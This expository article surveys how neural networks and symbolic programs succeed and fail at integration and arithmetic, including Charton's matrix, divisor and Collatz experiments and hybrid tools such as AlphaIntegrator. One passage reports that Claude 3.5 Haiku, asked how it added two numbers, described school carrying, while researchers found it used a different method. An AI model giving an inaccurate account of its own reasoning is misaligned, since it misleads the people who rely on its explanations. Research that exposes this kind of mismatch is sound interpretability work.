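The derivative is right wherever the formula is defined. But as x passes π, tan(x/2) goes from +∞ to −∞, and the formula drops by 2π/√3, although the integrand is smooth there. Substituting the endpoints 0 and 2π therefore gives 0 − 0 = 0, while the true area is 2π/√3, or about 3.63. Norman and Jeffrey warn about this use of antiderivatives. Lample and Charton's check would accept the formula from a network too, because it only tests the derivative.

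Programs can look for such jumps, but some that they report aren't real. *Understanding Branch Cuts of Expressions* (2013) calls a line a true cut if the function jumps there, and a spurious cut if an algorithm reports it even though the function is continuous across it. In one of its examples, the slightest change to a constant turns spurious cuts into true ones.

Unspecified constants cause trouble of their own. *Full analytical solution for the magnetic field of uniformly magnetized cylinder tiles* (2021) compares three antiderivatives of 1/√(x² + p) that computer algebra systems can produce:

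| Antiderivative | Where it works when p = 0 |
|---|---|
| log(√(x² + p) + x) | only for x > 0 |
| −log(√(x² + p) − x) | only for x < 0 |
| artanh(x/√(x² + p)) | nowhere |

Mathematica 10.1 returned the first and Rubi the third. All three are correct when p is positive, and they differ only by multiples of log p, which counts as a constant because it doesn't contain x. At p = 0 this constant becomes infinite. That case can easily arise when someone calculates a magnetic field, and the answer includes no warning about it.

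Choosing the constant of integration carefully can sometimes prevent this. The usual integral of xᵃ is x^(a+1)/(a + 1), which fails at a = −1. Subtracting the constant 1/(a + 1) gives (x^(a+1) − 1)/(a + 1), which approaches the correct answer, log x, as a approaches −1. *Integrals of functions containing parameters* (2020) develops this idea and credits it to William Kahan, who may have had it as early as 1959.

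Some wrong answers are plain bugs. Shafiq and colleagues mention a dataset of more than 20,000 polynomial problems, built to train networks, that uncovered bugs in computer algebra systems along the way. Shalyt and colleagues report that WolframAlpha, Wolfram's online calculator, returns a false value for the limit of

A·(2·tan(Bx/2)/(Bx))^(3C/(Bx)²)

as x approaches 0. The limit is A·e^(C/4), because for small x the expression in brackets is close to 1 + (Bx)²/12. This example is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers don't print WolframAlpha's answer, and the query they link to divides by (Bx)² where it should raise to a power. That is a different limit, and an infinite one unless A is 0.

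It is hard to say how often symbolic programs return wrong integrals. Abbasi's 2023 test checked the answers only for Mathematica, Rubi and Maple. For the other five systems, it counted an integral as solved if the program returned an antiderivative, which Abbasi assumed was correct.

### What sets off a failure

The 2019 model fails more often on numbers that are rare in its training data and on formulas larger than those it trained on. Piotrowski and colleagues found a similar dependence on data when they trained a separate network for each of 20 rewriting rules. A typical rule replaces one expression with a simpler equal one wherever it occurs. A symbolic program can apply such a rule once it is written into the program, but the networks had to learn it from examples. With more than 1,000 training examples, they applied their rules correctly in 79% to 90% of test cases, compared with 0%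 to 29% when they had fewer than 100.

But that program also has to recognise when the rule applies. Norman and Jeffrey ran into this problem while moving Rubi's rules out of Mathematica. Mathematica partly simplifies an expression before applying any rule, in ways it doesn't clearly document. For example, it turns (1 + x)·(x + 1) into a square but leaves x·((x + 1)² − 1 − x²) as a product, although this equals 2x². A rule for powers of x would then not match it. The same rules could behave differently in another system because it simplifies expressions differently.

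Shalyt and colleagues measured how much disguises like this matter. They inserted expressions equal to 1 into problems that SymPy could solve, such as

sinh(log(Ax + √(A²x² + 1)))/(Ax)

Like neural networks, symbolic solvers can fail when a problem changes slightly. SymPy's success rate fell from 100% on the original problems to 21.9% on the disguised ones, though the 100% exaggerates the fall a little because the researchers had used computer algebra to validate the original problems. SymPy couldn't recognise two of the five hardest kinds of disguise as equal to 1 even on their own. More surprisingly, it solved only 65.2% of the versions in which the researchers had merely inserted numbers. A programmed rule for a·cos(bx) works for any a and b, but longer problems pass through many rules and simplifications, and changing a number can evidently make one of them fail.

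### Reproducing, tracing and repairing

A symbolic program usually fails the same way every time, but *Introduction to the Symbolic Integration System* describes an exception. Mathematica's integrator gives some of its methods a time limit and tries something else when the time runs out. A faster computer may finish a method that a slower one gives up on, so the answer can depend on the machine. The suggested remedy is to limit the number of operations instead of the time. Giac has a different source of variation. In Abbasi's test, Giac printed a message that it had discarded a value and "replaced randomly" another in its place.

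The 2019 model is, if anything, easier to rerun, because beam search makes no random choices. Language models usually make random choices, so their scores can vary between runs, as with the scores of 16, 15 and 13 on the same 20 problems.

Symbolic programs have a clearer advantage in tracing an error to its cause. FriCAS's message "alglogextint: unimplemented" names the routine that stopped, and Rubi can list the rules it applied, so a reader can find the first wrong step. However, users can't inspect the code of commercial systems, Norman and Jeffrey call even open-source integrators opaque, and Rubi's supporting code has very few comments. An expert with enough patience can still find the faulty line, but no single number among the millions in a network is responsible for 469.

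These differences also affect how each system is repaired. In a symbolic solver, correcting a rule fixes every problem that depends on it. It can also break others, because the order of Rubi's rules affects its performance, and some integrals already send Rubi into an endless loop. According to the description of Mathematica's integrator, each improvement likewise raises the chance of trouble in something closely related. Abbasi publishes lists of integrals that an older version of a program solved and a newer one doesn't.

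Researchers repair a network by training it further on added examples. This can work very well, as when 300 extra examples made the Lyapunov network far better at finding barrier functions. But training adjusts all the network's weights at once, so researchers can't predict which problems it will stop solving correctly and must rerun the old tests to find out.

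## What rules trained networks have learned

Researchers could more easily predict which problems a network will fail on if they knew what procedure it has learned, but they disagree about what kind it is.

Davis compares the 2019 model to the worst possible student in a calculus class. He says that training on 80 million examples gave it only "a feeling of what integrands and their integrals look like", and that it learned no concepts or rules.

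Charton (2022), in *What is my math transformer doing?*, argues that transformers learn real mathematical properties from examples and that even their wrong answers stay "roughly right". In his view, poor generalization often comes from poorly chosen training data. Better data lets a network solve problems unlike most of its training examples, which would be hard to explain if networks "merely interpolate" between memorized examples.

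Networks may instead learn partial procedures, which work on some kinds of input and fail on the rest. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) defends a version of this view for language models. Charton has since moved toward it. In *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025), Charton and Narayanan conclude that their networks "do not learn a general algorithm", though they say the networks do learn deep properties of the problem.

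A network's wrong answers help show what it has learned. If it has learned only what answers usually look like, its errors should look plausible but have no exact relation to the problem. If it has learned real mathematical properties, even its errors should satisfy them. If it has learned partial procedures, it should be nearly perfect on some kinds of input and nearly always wrong on others, with errors that follow a rule. The clearest experiments use numbers, because an integral has many correct forms and there is no obvious way to measure how far off a wrong formula is.

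### Matrices

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. These two eigenvectors are at right angles. Symmetric matrices like this one always have a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other.

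Charton trained transformers to output the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of random symmetric matrices, with every eigenvector scaled to length 1. An answer counted as correct if its vectors reproduced its eigenvalues to within 5%. The table gives the percentage of test matrices for which each condition held.

| Network | Whole answer correct | Eigenvalues within 1% | Vector lengths correct |
|---|---|---|---|
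| 5×5 matrices | 92.0 | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| 5×5 matrices, half trained | 70 | 99.6 | 96.7 |
| 6×6 matrices | 43 | 99.6 | 93.1 |

The network for 6×6 matrices was wrong more often than right, but its eigenvalues were almost always correct. The errors were usually in the angles between eigenvectors, which should be right angles. For 5×5 matrices, 90% of the wrong answers had an angle that was off by more than 0.03 radians (about 1.7 degrees), compared with almost none of the correct answers.

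The correct lengths are weak evidence against Davis, because every recorded answer had vectors of length 1 and a network could learn this as a general feature of answers. The eigenvalues are much stronger evidence, because they depend on the particular matrix. However, *Linear algebra with transformers* describes finding eigenvalues as an easier task within the larger one. A network that has mastered only the easier task also fits the idea of partial procedures.

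Charton's networks for inverting matrices failed for a different reason. The inverse of a matrix undoes its effect. If a matrix multiplies one coordinate by 1,000 and leaves the other unchanged, its inverse multiplies them by 0.001 and 1. A network that writes 0.011 instead of 0.001 is off by only about 1% of the inverse's total size, but applying the matrix and then this supposed inverse multiplies the first coordinate by 11 instead of 1.

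Many of the network's failures support Charton's claim that wrong answers can be roughly right. On 5×5 matrices, 89.0% of its answers passed the strict test, which multiplies the answer by the original matrix, but 98.2% were within 5% of the true inverse. The failures were concentrated on matrices that stretch some directions far more than others, which cause trouble for every numerical method.

Charton also repeated the eigenvalue experiment described earlier with more kinds of matrices. In the table below, "ordinary" matrices have independent random entries, "long-tailed" ones have more widely spread and extreme eigenvalues, and "positive" ones have only positive eigenvalues. Each score is the percentage of 5×5 matrices whose eigenvalues the network found.

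| Training matrices | Ordinary | Long-tailed | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 39 | 1 |
| Long-tailed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Positive | 0 | 4 | 100 |

Long-tailed training data worked better even for ordinary matrices. With 8×8 matrices, a network trained on long-tailed ones solved 99% of ordinary ones after 13.2 million examples, while a network trained on ordinary ones solved only 0.5% of them after 36 million. Adding the missing kind of matrix to the training data was less effective. In *Linear algebra with transformers*, a network trained on ordinary and positive matrices solved 99% of positive ones but only 20% of long-tailed ones.

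Charton's claim that the success on positive matrices rules out interpolation between memorized examples is too strong. It relies on the fact that only 0.4% of the long-tailed 8×8 matrices have all positive eigenvalues, but 0.4% of 36 million training examples is about 140,000, so the network trained on many positive matrices. The matrix results still favour Charton's view overall, because a better choice of data removed failures that a poor choice had caused.

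### Greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers to find this divisor for pairs of numbers up to one million. When the numbers were written in base 10, the network was right on 84.7% of random pairs.

The network could get that score while having learned little, because about 61% of random pairs have a greatest common divisor of 1 and another 15% have 2. Of the possible answers from 1 to 100, it got only 13 right: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. Apart from 1, all are products of 2s and 5s, the prime factors of 10.

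The network's answers followed a simple rule: give the largest number on this list that divides both inputs. Take 600,018 and 600,024, whose greatest common divisor is 6:

- Both numbers end in an even digit, so 2 divides both.
- The first number ends in 18, which is not a multiple of 4. This rules out 4 and its multiples.
- Neither number ends in 0 or 5, which rules out 5 and its multiples.
- The largest number left on the list is 2, so the network answers 2.

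Euclid's algorithm, the standard method, takes two steps. Dividing 600,024 by 600,018 leaves a remainder of 6, and 6 divides 600,018 exactly, so the answer is 6. The network never outputs 6 because 3 is not on its list. Testing for divisibility by 3 in base 10 requires adding up all the digits, whereas the last few digits are enough for every number on the list.

The same rule gives 4 when the true answer is 12, 5 when it is 15, and 1 when it is 7. For almost every true divisor, the network gave the same answer for about 99.9% of the pairs with that divisor. A vague sense of which answers are plausible would be unlikely to produce such consistent results. The rule is real mathematics, but it gives the correct answer only for some divisors, so this result best fits the idea that networks learn partial procedures.

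The divisors the network learned depended heavily on the base the numbers were written in, even though a number has the same divisors in every base. It learned 27 divisors in base 30, which has the prime factors 2, 3 and 5, but only 1 and 31 in base 31, which is prime.

Longer training can extend the list. In one run with base 1000, the network made no visible progress for about 100 epochs, each with 300,000 examples. Then its accuracy on pairs with a greatest common divisor of 3 rose from 0.2% to 93% in five epochs. It soon learned multiples of 3, such as 6 and 15. Charton compares this to a sieve, because each new prime splits each existing group of pairs by whether it divides both numbers.

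Changing the training data helped more. The table shows three networks for base 10, tested on the same kinds of pairs.

| Training data | Accuracy on random pairs (%) | Correct divisors up to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs up to one million | 84.7 | 13 |
| Small numbers as common as large ones | 97.6 | 48 |
| Same, with large divisors more common | 94.3 | 65 |

The last network learned the most divisors but scored lower than the second on random pairs, because most of those pairs have small greatest common divisors. These gains support Charton's emphasis on training data, but more data of the right kind helped the networks learn more divisors without leading them to learn Euclid's algorithm.

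When all divisors from 1 to 100 were equally common in training, the network kept grouping pairs in the same way but changed its answer for the group. At one point, it answered 1 for pairs whose true divisor was 1, 3, 7, 9 or 11, and its accuracy on random pairs was 81%. One epoch later, it answered 11 or 19 for most of these pairs, and its accuracy fell to 6%. After another epoch, it answered 73, and its accuracy was 4%. With ordinary data, 1 is by far the most common divisor in this group, so it is the best guess. When every divisor is equally common, training doesn't favor 1. Davis could fairly point out that the network's correct answer of 1 had depended on how often 1 appeared in training.

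### Collatz sequences

Each step of a Collatz sequence halves the current number n if it is even and replaces it with (3n + 1)/2 if it is odd. Charton and Narayanan trained networks to compute a "long Collatz step", which starts from an odd number, applies the rule for odd numbers until the result is even, then halves until it is odd again. From 7, the odd rule gives 11, 17 and 26, and one halving gives 13. The network is given 7 and must output 13 directly.

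A program for this needs two loops of varying length. If the odd rule applies k times and halving applies h times, the result is

((3/2)ᵏ·(n + 1) − 1)/2ʰ

For 7, k is 3 and h is 1, so the formula gives 13. The hard part is finding k and h, which depend on how n ends in binary. The number of 1s at the end is k, and the digits before them determine h. For example, every number ending in 00111, including 7, has k = 3 and h = 1.

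Charton and Narayanan trained 56 networks, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million odd numbers up to a trillion. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32. But all the networks learned the same kinds of numbers, in the same order, and their accuracy rose in the same jumps:

| Accuracy after the jump | Newly learned binary endings | k and h for each |
|---|---|---|
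| 25% | 001 | 1 and 1 |
| 37% | 1011 | 2 and 1 |
| 56% | 1101, 00111 | 1 and 2, 3 and 1 |
| 72% | 00101, 10011, 101111 | 1 and 3, 2 and 2, 4 and 1 |

The boundaries between these groups were sharp. The base-11 network was right on over 96% of numbers ending in 001 or 1011, and on less than 1% of all others.

Its errors were just as regular. The number 13 is 1101 in binary, so it needs one odd step, which gives 20, and two halvings, which give 10 and then 5. A network that has learned only one halving stops at 10, twice the correct answer. In odd bases, about 70% of all errors were the correct answer multiplied by 2, 4, 8 or another power of 2. When a number needed more odd steps than the network had learned, the network usually calculated as if k were the largest value it had learned and h were 1. Overall, more than 90% of errors came from using the wrong loop lengths in an otherwise correct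 calculation.

This is the clearest evidence that a network can learn part of a procedure. The network applies one formula accurately but has learned only some of the values to put into it. The results also support Charton's earlier claim that wrong answers keep many of the mathematical properties of correct ones, and they are hard to explain if the network has learned only what answers tend to look like.

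Rebalancing the training data is clearly a less reliable fix here than it was for common divisors. Half of all odd numbers have k = 1, a quarter have k = 2, and so on, so long loops may be hard to learn only because they are rare. To test this, Charton and Narayanan made values of k from 1 to 16 equally common in training, or at least less unequal. All the odd-base networks then scored 1.3% or less. They conclude that changing the data made performance worse or, at best, no better, but their figures for even bases are more mixed. With the milder change, base 54 improved from 90.3% to 97.3%, while base 10 fell from 93.6% to 90.7%.

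It is also unclear how the odd-base networks recognize binary endings. In base 3, unlike base 10, the last digit doesn't show whether a number is even, so a network has to combine all the digits. When Charton and Narayanan trained networks solely to convert numbers between bases, only 8 of 108 reached 98% accuracy. Experiments on inputs and outputs can identify the rule that a network's answers follow, but they can't show how its weights carry out that rule.

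### Addition and subtraction inside language models

Nikankin and colleagues studied how four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They examined individual neurons, the units within each layer that each compute one number. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of that layer's total, were enough to produce correct answers.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one responds when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond when, say, the first number is even or falls within a certain range. Together, such neurons can identify the correct answer. Suppose one raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those from 140 to 165, and a third raises those ending in 8. Only 158, the correct answer, gets a higher score from all three.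 Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", meaning a loose collection of rules of thumb.

To test the explanation, the researchers switched off all neurons of one type at a time. On prompts that fit the neurons' pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. Neurons of other types still supported the right answer, which kept accuracy from collapsing. In another test, the researchers switched off neurons of several types that matched each prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of these per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The same happened in copies of the model saved much earlier in training, so the rules of thumb had not replaced an earlier method.

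On average, prompts the model answered wrongly matched more of these neurons than prompts it answered correctly, so its errors didn't come from a shortage of rules. However, the neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker on the prompts it got wrong.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a similar division of labour in their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one part estimates that the sum is near 92, and another works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in school, but the researchers found that it had used a different method. The part that handles 6 and 9 was also active in very different texts, including one where the model had to add 36 to 1959 to predict the publication year of a journal's volume 36. A partial rule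 can therefore apply quite generally.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something closer to a single algorithm. They report that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix, or spiral. A point's height can represent the number's size, and its angle can represent the number's place in a repeating cycle, such as its last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add two numbers by combining their helices, much as one adds turns of a clock hand. On a dial with ten positions, for example, 6 steps followed by 9 more end at 5, the last digit of 15.

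The two accounts may be partly compatible, because rules about last digits could use such angles. Nikankin and colleagues likewise think the repeating patterns found in earlier work are only part of the mechanism. Their own account also has limits. They defined the types of rule themselves, and 91% of the important neurons fit at least one type. Llama3-8B reads any number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it can't easily add column by column as people do. The 2019 model reads every digit separately, so it might have learned something different.

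### Applying a learned rule repeatedly

If loops are the hard part, a designer can build the loop into the system and leave the network to learn what happens inside it. Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti (2025), in *Learning neuro-symbolic convergent term rewriting systems*, did this for simplifying formulas. Their system has three parts. A Selector finds a piece of the formula that is ready to calculate, a Solver writes its value, and a Combiner puts that value back into the formula. The process then starts again:

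1. In 12 + (3 − (4 + 5)), the Selector picks 4 + 5 and the Solver writes 9.
2. In 12 + (3 − 9), the Selector picks 3 − 9 and the Solver writes −6.
3. The Solver turns 12 + (−6) into 6.
4. Given the single number 6, the Solver writes a special symbol that ends the process.

The Selector and Solver are transformers that learn from examples. The Combiner needs no training because it only finds the selected piece and replaces it. In the main version, the Selector proposes many candidates for each step, and the system discards any that don't exactly match part of the formula. The Selector's attention is also limited to nearby tokens, because it can identify 4 + 5 as ready to solve without the far end of a long formula. With unrestricted attention, it generalized less well to harder formulas.

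Petruzzellis and colleagues trained the Selector on formulas with up to three levels of nested brackets, then tested the system on more deeply nested formulas in logic, arithmetic, simple algebra and list operations. The logic formulas had up to 12 levels. The system clearly outperformed GPT-4o and a transformer designed for this kind of generalization, and it matched or beat o1-preview. Both OpenAI models date from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current language models. The more important result is that the system could handle much deeper formulas than those used in training.

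However, the test covered only one kind of generalization. The researchers kept only the remainder after dividing each result by 100, so all the numbers stayed below 100 in size and the Solver never had to calculate with longer numbers than it had been trained on. The result favours the idea of partial procedures, but it also shows that a rule a network has learned for small pieces can solve large problems if something else repeats it reliably.

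### From arithmetic to integration

None of these experiments involved the 2019 model, and integration differs from the tasks they tested. The rewriting system relies on a guarantee that the process always ends and that the order of steps doesn't affect the result, but integration has no such guarantee. Splitting a sum can turn a solvable integral into two that have no elementary answer, and integrating eˣ·sin x by parts twice brings back the original integral. A solver therefore has to choose steps that are useful as well as correct.

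Researchers also knew which properties to examine in the number problems, because theory shows that last digits matter for common divisors and explains why binary endings matter for Collatz steps. Nobody has found a comparable way to sort integrals into those a network has learned and those it hasn't. Sorting them by type of function doesn't work. The 2019 model's first answer was wrong for 28% of the functions a·cos(bx) that Welleck and colleagues tried, whereas scores in the Collatz experiment were nearly perfect or nearly zero. Either some other property separates the model's successes from its failures, or it learned integration in a less orderly way.

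The results on numbers probably apply best to the coefficients in an integral. To write (a/b)·sin(bx) with its fraction in lowest terms, a network has to divide a and b by their greatest common divisor. In an additional experiment, Charton trained transformers specifically to reduce fractions, and they failed to learn it. Those fractions contained much larger numbers than most integrals do, and the 2019 model did correctly reduce 30/39 to 10/13. Still, Welleck and colleagues' published code would make it fairly easy to sort the model's answers for a·cos(bx) by the greatest common divisor of a and b and check whether its failures cluster at particular divisors.

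## Letting a network choose the steps and a symbolic program carry them out

The 2019 model integrated 17·cos(83x) as (1/17)·sin(83x), which has the right form but the wrong coefficient. Several research groups have since divided the work between a network and a symbolic program. The network examines the integrand and proposes a step, such as substituting u = 83x, and the program carries it out. The program works out that dx = du/83, rewrites the problem as (17/83)·∫cos u du, and returns (17/83)·sin(83x), so the network never has to produce the coefficient.

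A bad proposal in such a system can waste time or lead to a clumsy answer or none at all, but it shouldn't lead to a wrong one. In their survey, Shafiq and colleagues find that most work on machine learning in computer algebra takes this approach. It suits the field because many exact algorithms leave a choice open. For example, one method for studying systems of polynomial equations and inequalities cuts space into cells, and somebody has to pick an order for the variables. In an example from the survey, one order produces 13 cells and the other 89, and both results are correct.

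### What the guarantee requires

The symbolic program must carry out every step correctly and refuse steps that don't apply. If the network proposes the power rule for sin x, the program must leave the integral unchanged. The program must also check any formula the network writes before the system uses it in the answer. The network can safely write the u in a substitution, because the program works out everything else and an unhelpful u only produces a harder integral.

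Even if the network chooses better steps, the symbolic program may still make errors, such as replacing √(x²) with x or returning an antiderivative with a jump in it.

Correct steps also don't guarantee an answer. A system that skips a method that a network predicted would fail can miss an integral it could have solved, unless it tries the skipped methods at the end. Without a limit on time or steps, the system could also keep applying correct steps forever.

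### Choosing among Maple's methods

Maple's integration command looks the problem up in a table, then tries 12 methods in a fixed order until one works. *Transformers to Predict the Applicability of Symbolic Integration Routines* (Barket, England and colleagues, 2024) reports what each method does with sin x. Risch's algorithm returns −cos x, a version of Risch–Norman returns −cos x − 1, and another method returns −2/(1 + tan²(x/2)). Six methods fail. Maple normally stops at the first success, so the order of the methods determines which answer the user gets.

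In *Symbolic Integration Algorithm Selection with Machine Learning*, Barket, England and Gerhard (2024) trained networks to pick the integration method that gives the shortest answer. They measured length by the space a formula takes up in Maple, which stores repeated parts only once. The shortest answer by this measure isn't always the one a person would prefer. For the integral of sin(log x)/x, −xⁱ/2 − 1/(2xⁱ), where i is the square root of −1, is shorter by this measure than −cos(log x).

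The networks were trained on 100,000 problems from five generators, including those of Lample and Charton. Some were LSTMs, which read the formula as a sequence, and the others were tree LSTMs, in which each operator combines information from its operands. On 25,000 new problems from the same generators, the tree LSTMs chose a method that gave the shortest answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for Maple's fixed order of methods and 56.8% for the sequence LSTMs.

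Most of that lead disappeared on Maplesoft's own test suite. Among its 7,413 elementary problems, the tree networks beat Maple on 633 and lost on 578, a difference of less than one percentage point. When answers within 5% or 10% of the shortest also counted, Maple came out ahead.

Barket and colleagues suspected in 2025 that the training goal was part of the problem. The networks had been trained only to recognize the best method, so a close second counted as just as wrong as the worst choice. Training them to predict the size of each method's answer helped a little, but predictions with the same total error can still lead to different choices. Suppose two methods give answers of size 10 and 13. Predictions of 14 and 13 have the same total error as predictions of 6 and 13, but only the second pair leads to the method with the smaller answer.

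They therefore trained a network to put the methods in order. The network gives every method a score, with lower scores for better methods. For each pair of methods that solve a training problem, the penalty is proportional to

log(1 + e^(p − q))

where p is the score of the method with the shorter answer and q is the other's score. If p is 3 below q, this comes to about 0.05, and if p is 3 above q, to about 3.05. Pairs near the top of the ranking get more weight.

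The best network trained on a million problems, some involving special functions, was a transformer that receives each token's position in the tree. It chose a best method for almost 90% of generated problems and 73% of the 13,040 problems in Maplesoft's suite. When answers within 10% of the shortest were also counted, its score on the suite was 80.4%, which is 17.3 percentage points higher than that of Maple's fixed order. Unlike the 2024 networks, it kept a clear lead over Maple on problems that didn't come from the generators.

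The network's choice can give the user a much simpler answer. When integrating log(x⁴ + 1)/x, Maple usually returns four logarithms and four special functions, all containing complex numbers. The network picked a method that gives −¼·polylog(2, −x⁴), although the paper prints this without the minus sign. For r²·cos²x + r²·sin²x, a milder version of Davis's disguised constant, it picked a method that gives r²x directly.

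On the suite, 57% of the network's wrong choices involved unspecified constants, such as a in ax² + 1. The training problems had none, so the researchers replaced these constants with the token for a large integer. Only 26.5% of the wrong choices were the worst method available. In July, England (2026) said in *Machine Learning Symbolic Integration Algorithm Selection* that the system "should be part of Maple 2027".

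### Predicting whether a method will work

The 2025 system first predicts which methods will produce any answer and ranks those ahead of the rest. Maple already does something similar for four of its methods, using short checks that experts wrote. Barket and colleagues trained a small transformer for each method and compared the transformers with these checks. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of correct predictions, and precision is how often a method works when it is predicted to.

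| Method | Accuracy, Maple's check | Accuracy, transformer | Precision, Maple's check | Precision, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager | 67.6 | 98.2 | 15.9 | 92.2 |
| MeijerG | 88.7 | 96.8 | 57.8 | 89.6 |
| Pseudoelliptic | 62.6 | 99.3 | 2.0 | 62.9 |
| Gosper | 92.5 | 94.0 | 80.2 | 92.1 |

Precision matters most here, because trying a method that fails wastes time, while skipping one that would have worked may do no harm if another also works. When the pseudoelliptic method passes Maple's check, it still fails 98% of the time.

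The 99.3% accuracy for that method is less impressive than it looks, because the method works on fewer than 1% of the test problems and a network that always predicted failure would score about as well. Among the 19,287 problems that passed Maple's check, the method worked on about 390, and the transformer made about 380 errors. Given its precision, the transformer must have missed most of the problems on which the method worked.

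The other methods have no check, so Maple always tries them when it reaches them. One of them, derivative divides, works on 28% of the problems, and a transformer predicted with 94% accuracy whether it would work. Networks may be able to save the most work on these methods.

How much time the transformers save overall is still unclear, because the researchers did not measure Maple's total running time with them in place. Maple's checks take about a millionth of a second. The transformers took 0.09 seconds, which the paper gives once as the time for a batch of 1,024 problems and once as the time for a single problem. The batch figure fits the paper's other measurements better, but a user who integrates one function at a time doesn't get the benefit of a batch.

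Combining both kinds of check looks sensible. When Maple's checks for the Trager, pseudoelliptic and Gosper methods reject a problem, the rejection proves that the method can't solve it. Maple could keep those checks and run a transformer only on the problems that pass.

The 2025 system needed fewer attempts when it predicted which methods would succeed before ranking them. Over 50,000 elementary problems, it took 93,845 attempts to find answers with ranking alone and 57,411 with both stages. That is 39% fewer, not the 63.5% fewer that Barket and colleagues state at one point. However, the two-stage system sometimes discarded the best method, which lowered the share of shortest answers from 89.6% to 87.8%.

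The researchers also used a technique that estimates how much each input token raises or lowers a transformer's prediction. For Risch's algorithm, the token for absolute value consistently lowered it. Experts found this reasonable, because nobody has proved that the algorithm works with absolute values. Maple was not checking for them, so the researchers suggested a check to its developers, who can add it whether or not they adopt the networks. This is only one finding, and interpreting it took an expert. The technique also scores tokens individually, while whether a method applies probably depends mostly on combinations of tokens.

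### Choosing rules one step at a time

Each of Maple's methods is a large program that tries to solve the whole integral. A network can also choose much smaller steps, like the rules a student applies. SymPy's integral_steps function applies such rules, trying them in a fixed order at every step. Sharma, Nagpal and Balın (2023), in *SIRD*, modified the function to record each expression and the rule SymPy applied to it. They ran it on Lample and Charton's forward problems and collected two million of these pairs, covering 24 rules.

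For substitution and integration by parts, a pair also includes the expression to use. For e^(arctan x)/(1 + x²), one recorded choice is to substitute u = arctan x. That leaves the integral of eᵘ, which another rule solves to give e^(arctan x).

A transformer trained on these pairs chose the same rule as SymPy 82.9% of the time. Most of these matches were easy choices. The rules for sums and constant factors made up about 60% of the test, and the network matched SymPy on 99.99% and 98% of them, respectively. It matched SymPy on only 57% of substitutions and 67% of integrations by parts. A mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, because several rules may work.

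Sharma and colleagues then let the network set the order in which SymPy tries its rules. They tested this on 7,000 forward problems. None contained hyperbolic functions, which integral_steps handles poorly.

| | SymPy's fixed order | The network's order |
|---|---|---|
| Branches explored per problem | 94.2 | 16.7 |
| Seconds per problem | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Problems solved | 95.47% | 95.93% |

The search became nearly six times smaller but only 2.3 times faster, presumably because SymPy now runs a network at each step. SymPy also solved about 32 more problems out of 7,000, including eˣ + (arccos x)².

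The 2019 model solved 97.38% of the same problems, about 100 more than the guided search. SymPy's main integration command, which uses Risch–Norman, had already solved every forward problem when Lample and Charton made the data. The guided search is therefore a faster version of SymPy's weaker integrator.

A network that imitates SymPy's choices also learns the bad ones. In *Replacing Heuristic Ordering with Learned Policies for Symbolic Integration*, John, Barket and England (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train a network to choose among the same 24 rules. They trained it on 50,000 problems with no recorded solutions, rewarding it for reaching correct answers in few steps and penalizing it for trying rules that didn't apply. The network needed 76.6% fewer function calls than SymPy's fixed rule order.

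### AlphaIntegrator

*AlphaIntegrator*, by Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev, gives the network more control. Given an expression that contains an integral, a transformer writes the part to change, one of 45 actions, and any parameters the action needs. Some actions recognize a standard integral, such as that of sec²x. Others split sums, substitute, integrate by parts or rewrite trigonometric functions. A symbolic program then applies the action or reports that the action can't be applied.

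A beam search of width 5 produces several proposals at each step. The system tries the most probable valid one first, can go back to the others, and stops when no integral sign is left. The transformer has only 10 million parameters and was trained on 42.5 million steps, most of them from SymPy's step-by-step solutions to random problems.

The paper uses the integral of x·(4x + log x − 2) to illustrate a single action. A complete solution could go like this:

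| Chosen action | Expression after the program applies it |
|---|---|
| Expand the product | ∫(4x² + x·log x − 2x) dx |
| Split the sum | ∫4x² dx + ∫x·log x dx − ∫2x dx |
| Take out constants and use the power rule | (4/3)x³ − x² + ∫x·log x dx |
| Integrate by parts with u = log x, dv = x dx | (4/3)x³ − x² + ½x²·log x − ∫½x dx |
| Take out the constant and use the power rule | (4/3)x³ + ½x²·log x − (5/4)x² |

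Differentiating the last line gives the original integrand, 4x² + x·log x − 2x. The action shown in the paper is the substitution y = log x, which produces ∫(y + 4eʸ − 2)·e²ʸ dy. This is also correct and leads to the same answer, but in more steps.

A worse choice would be u = x and dv = log x dx in the fourth row. The program would then replace ∫x·log x dx with

x·(x·log x − x) − ∫(x·log x − x) dx

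which contains the integral it was supposed to remove. The equation is true but hasn't helped, so the search would do better to return to another proposal.

AlphaIntegrator solved 87.3% of 10,000 new problems with a limit of 10 seconds each, while SymPy's step-by-step integrator solved 83.3% with a limit of 120 seconds. AlphaIntegrator explored 12.9 expressions per solved problem and SymPy 25.6. The network could surpass SymPy, its main source of training data, partly because SymPy's rules have simple gaps. SymPy failed on x·cosh x, for example, because it didn't apply integration by parts. The training data also included solutions that the researchers had built with integration by parts, which may have taught the network to solve problems that SymPy couldn't.

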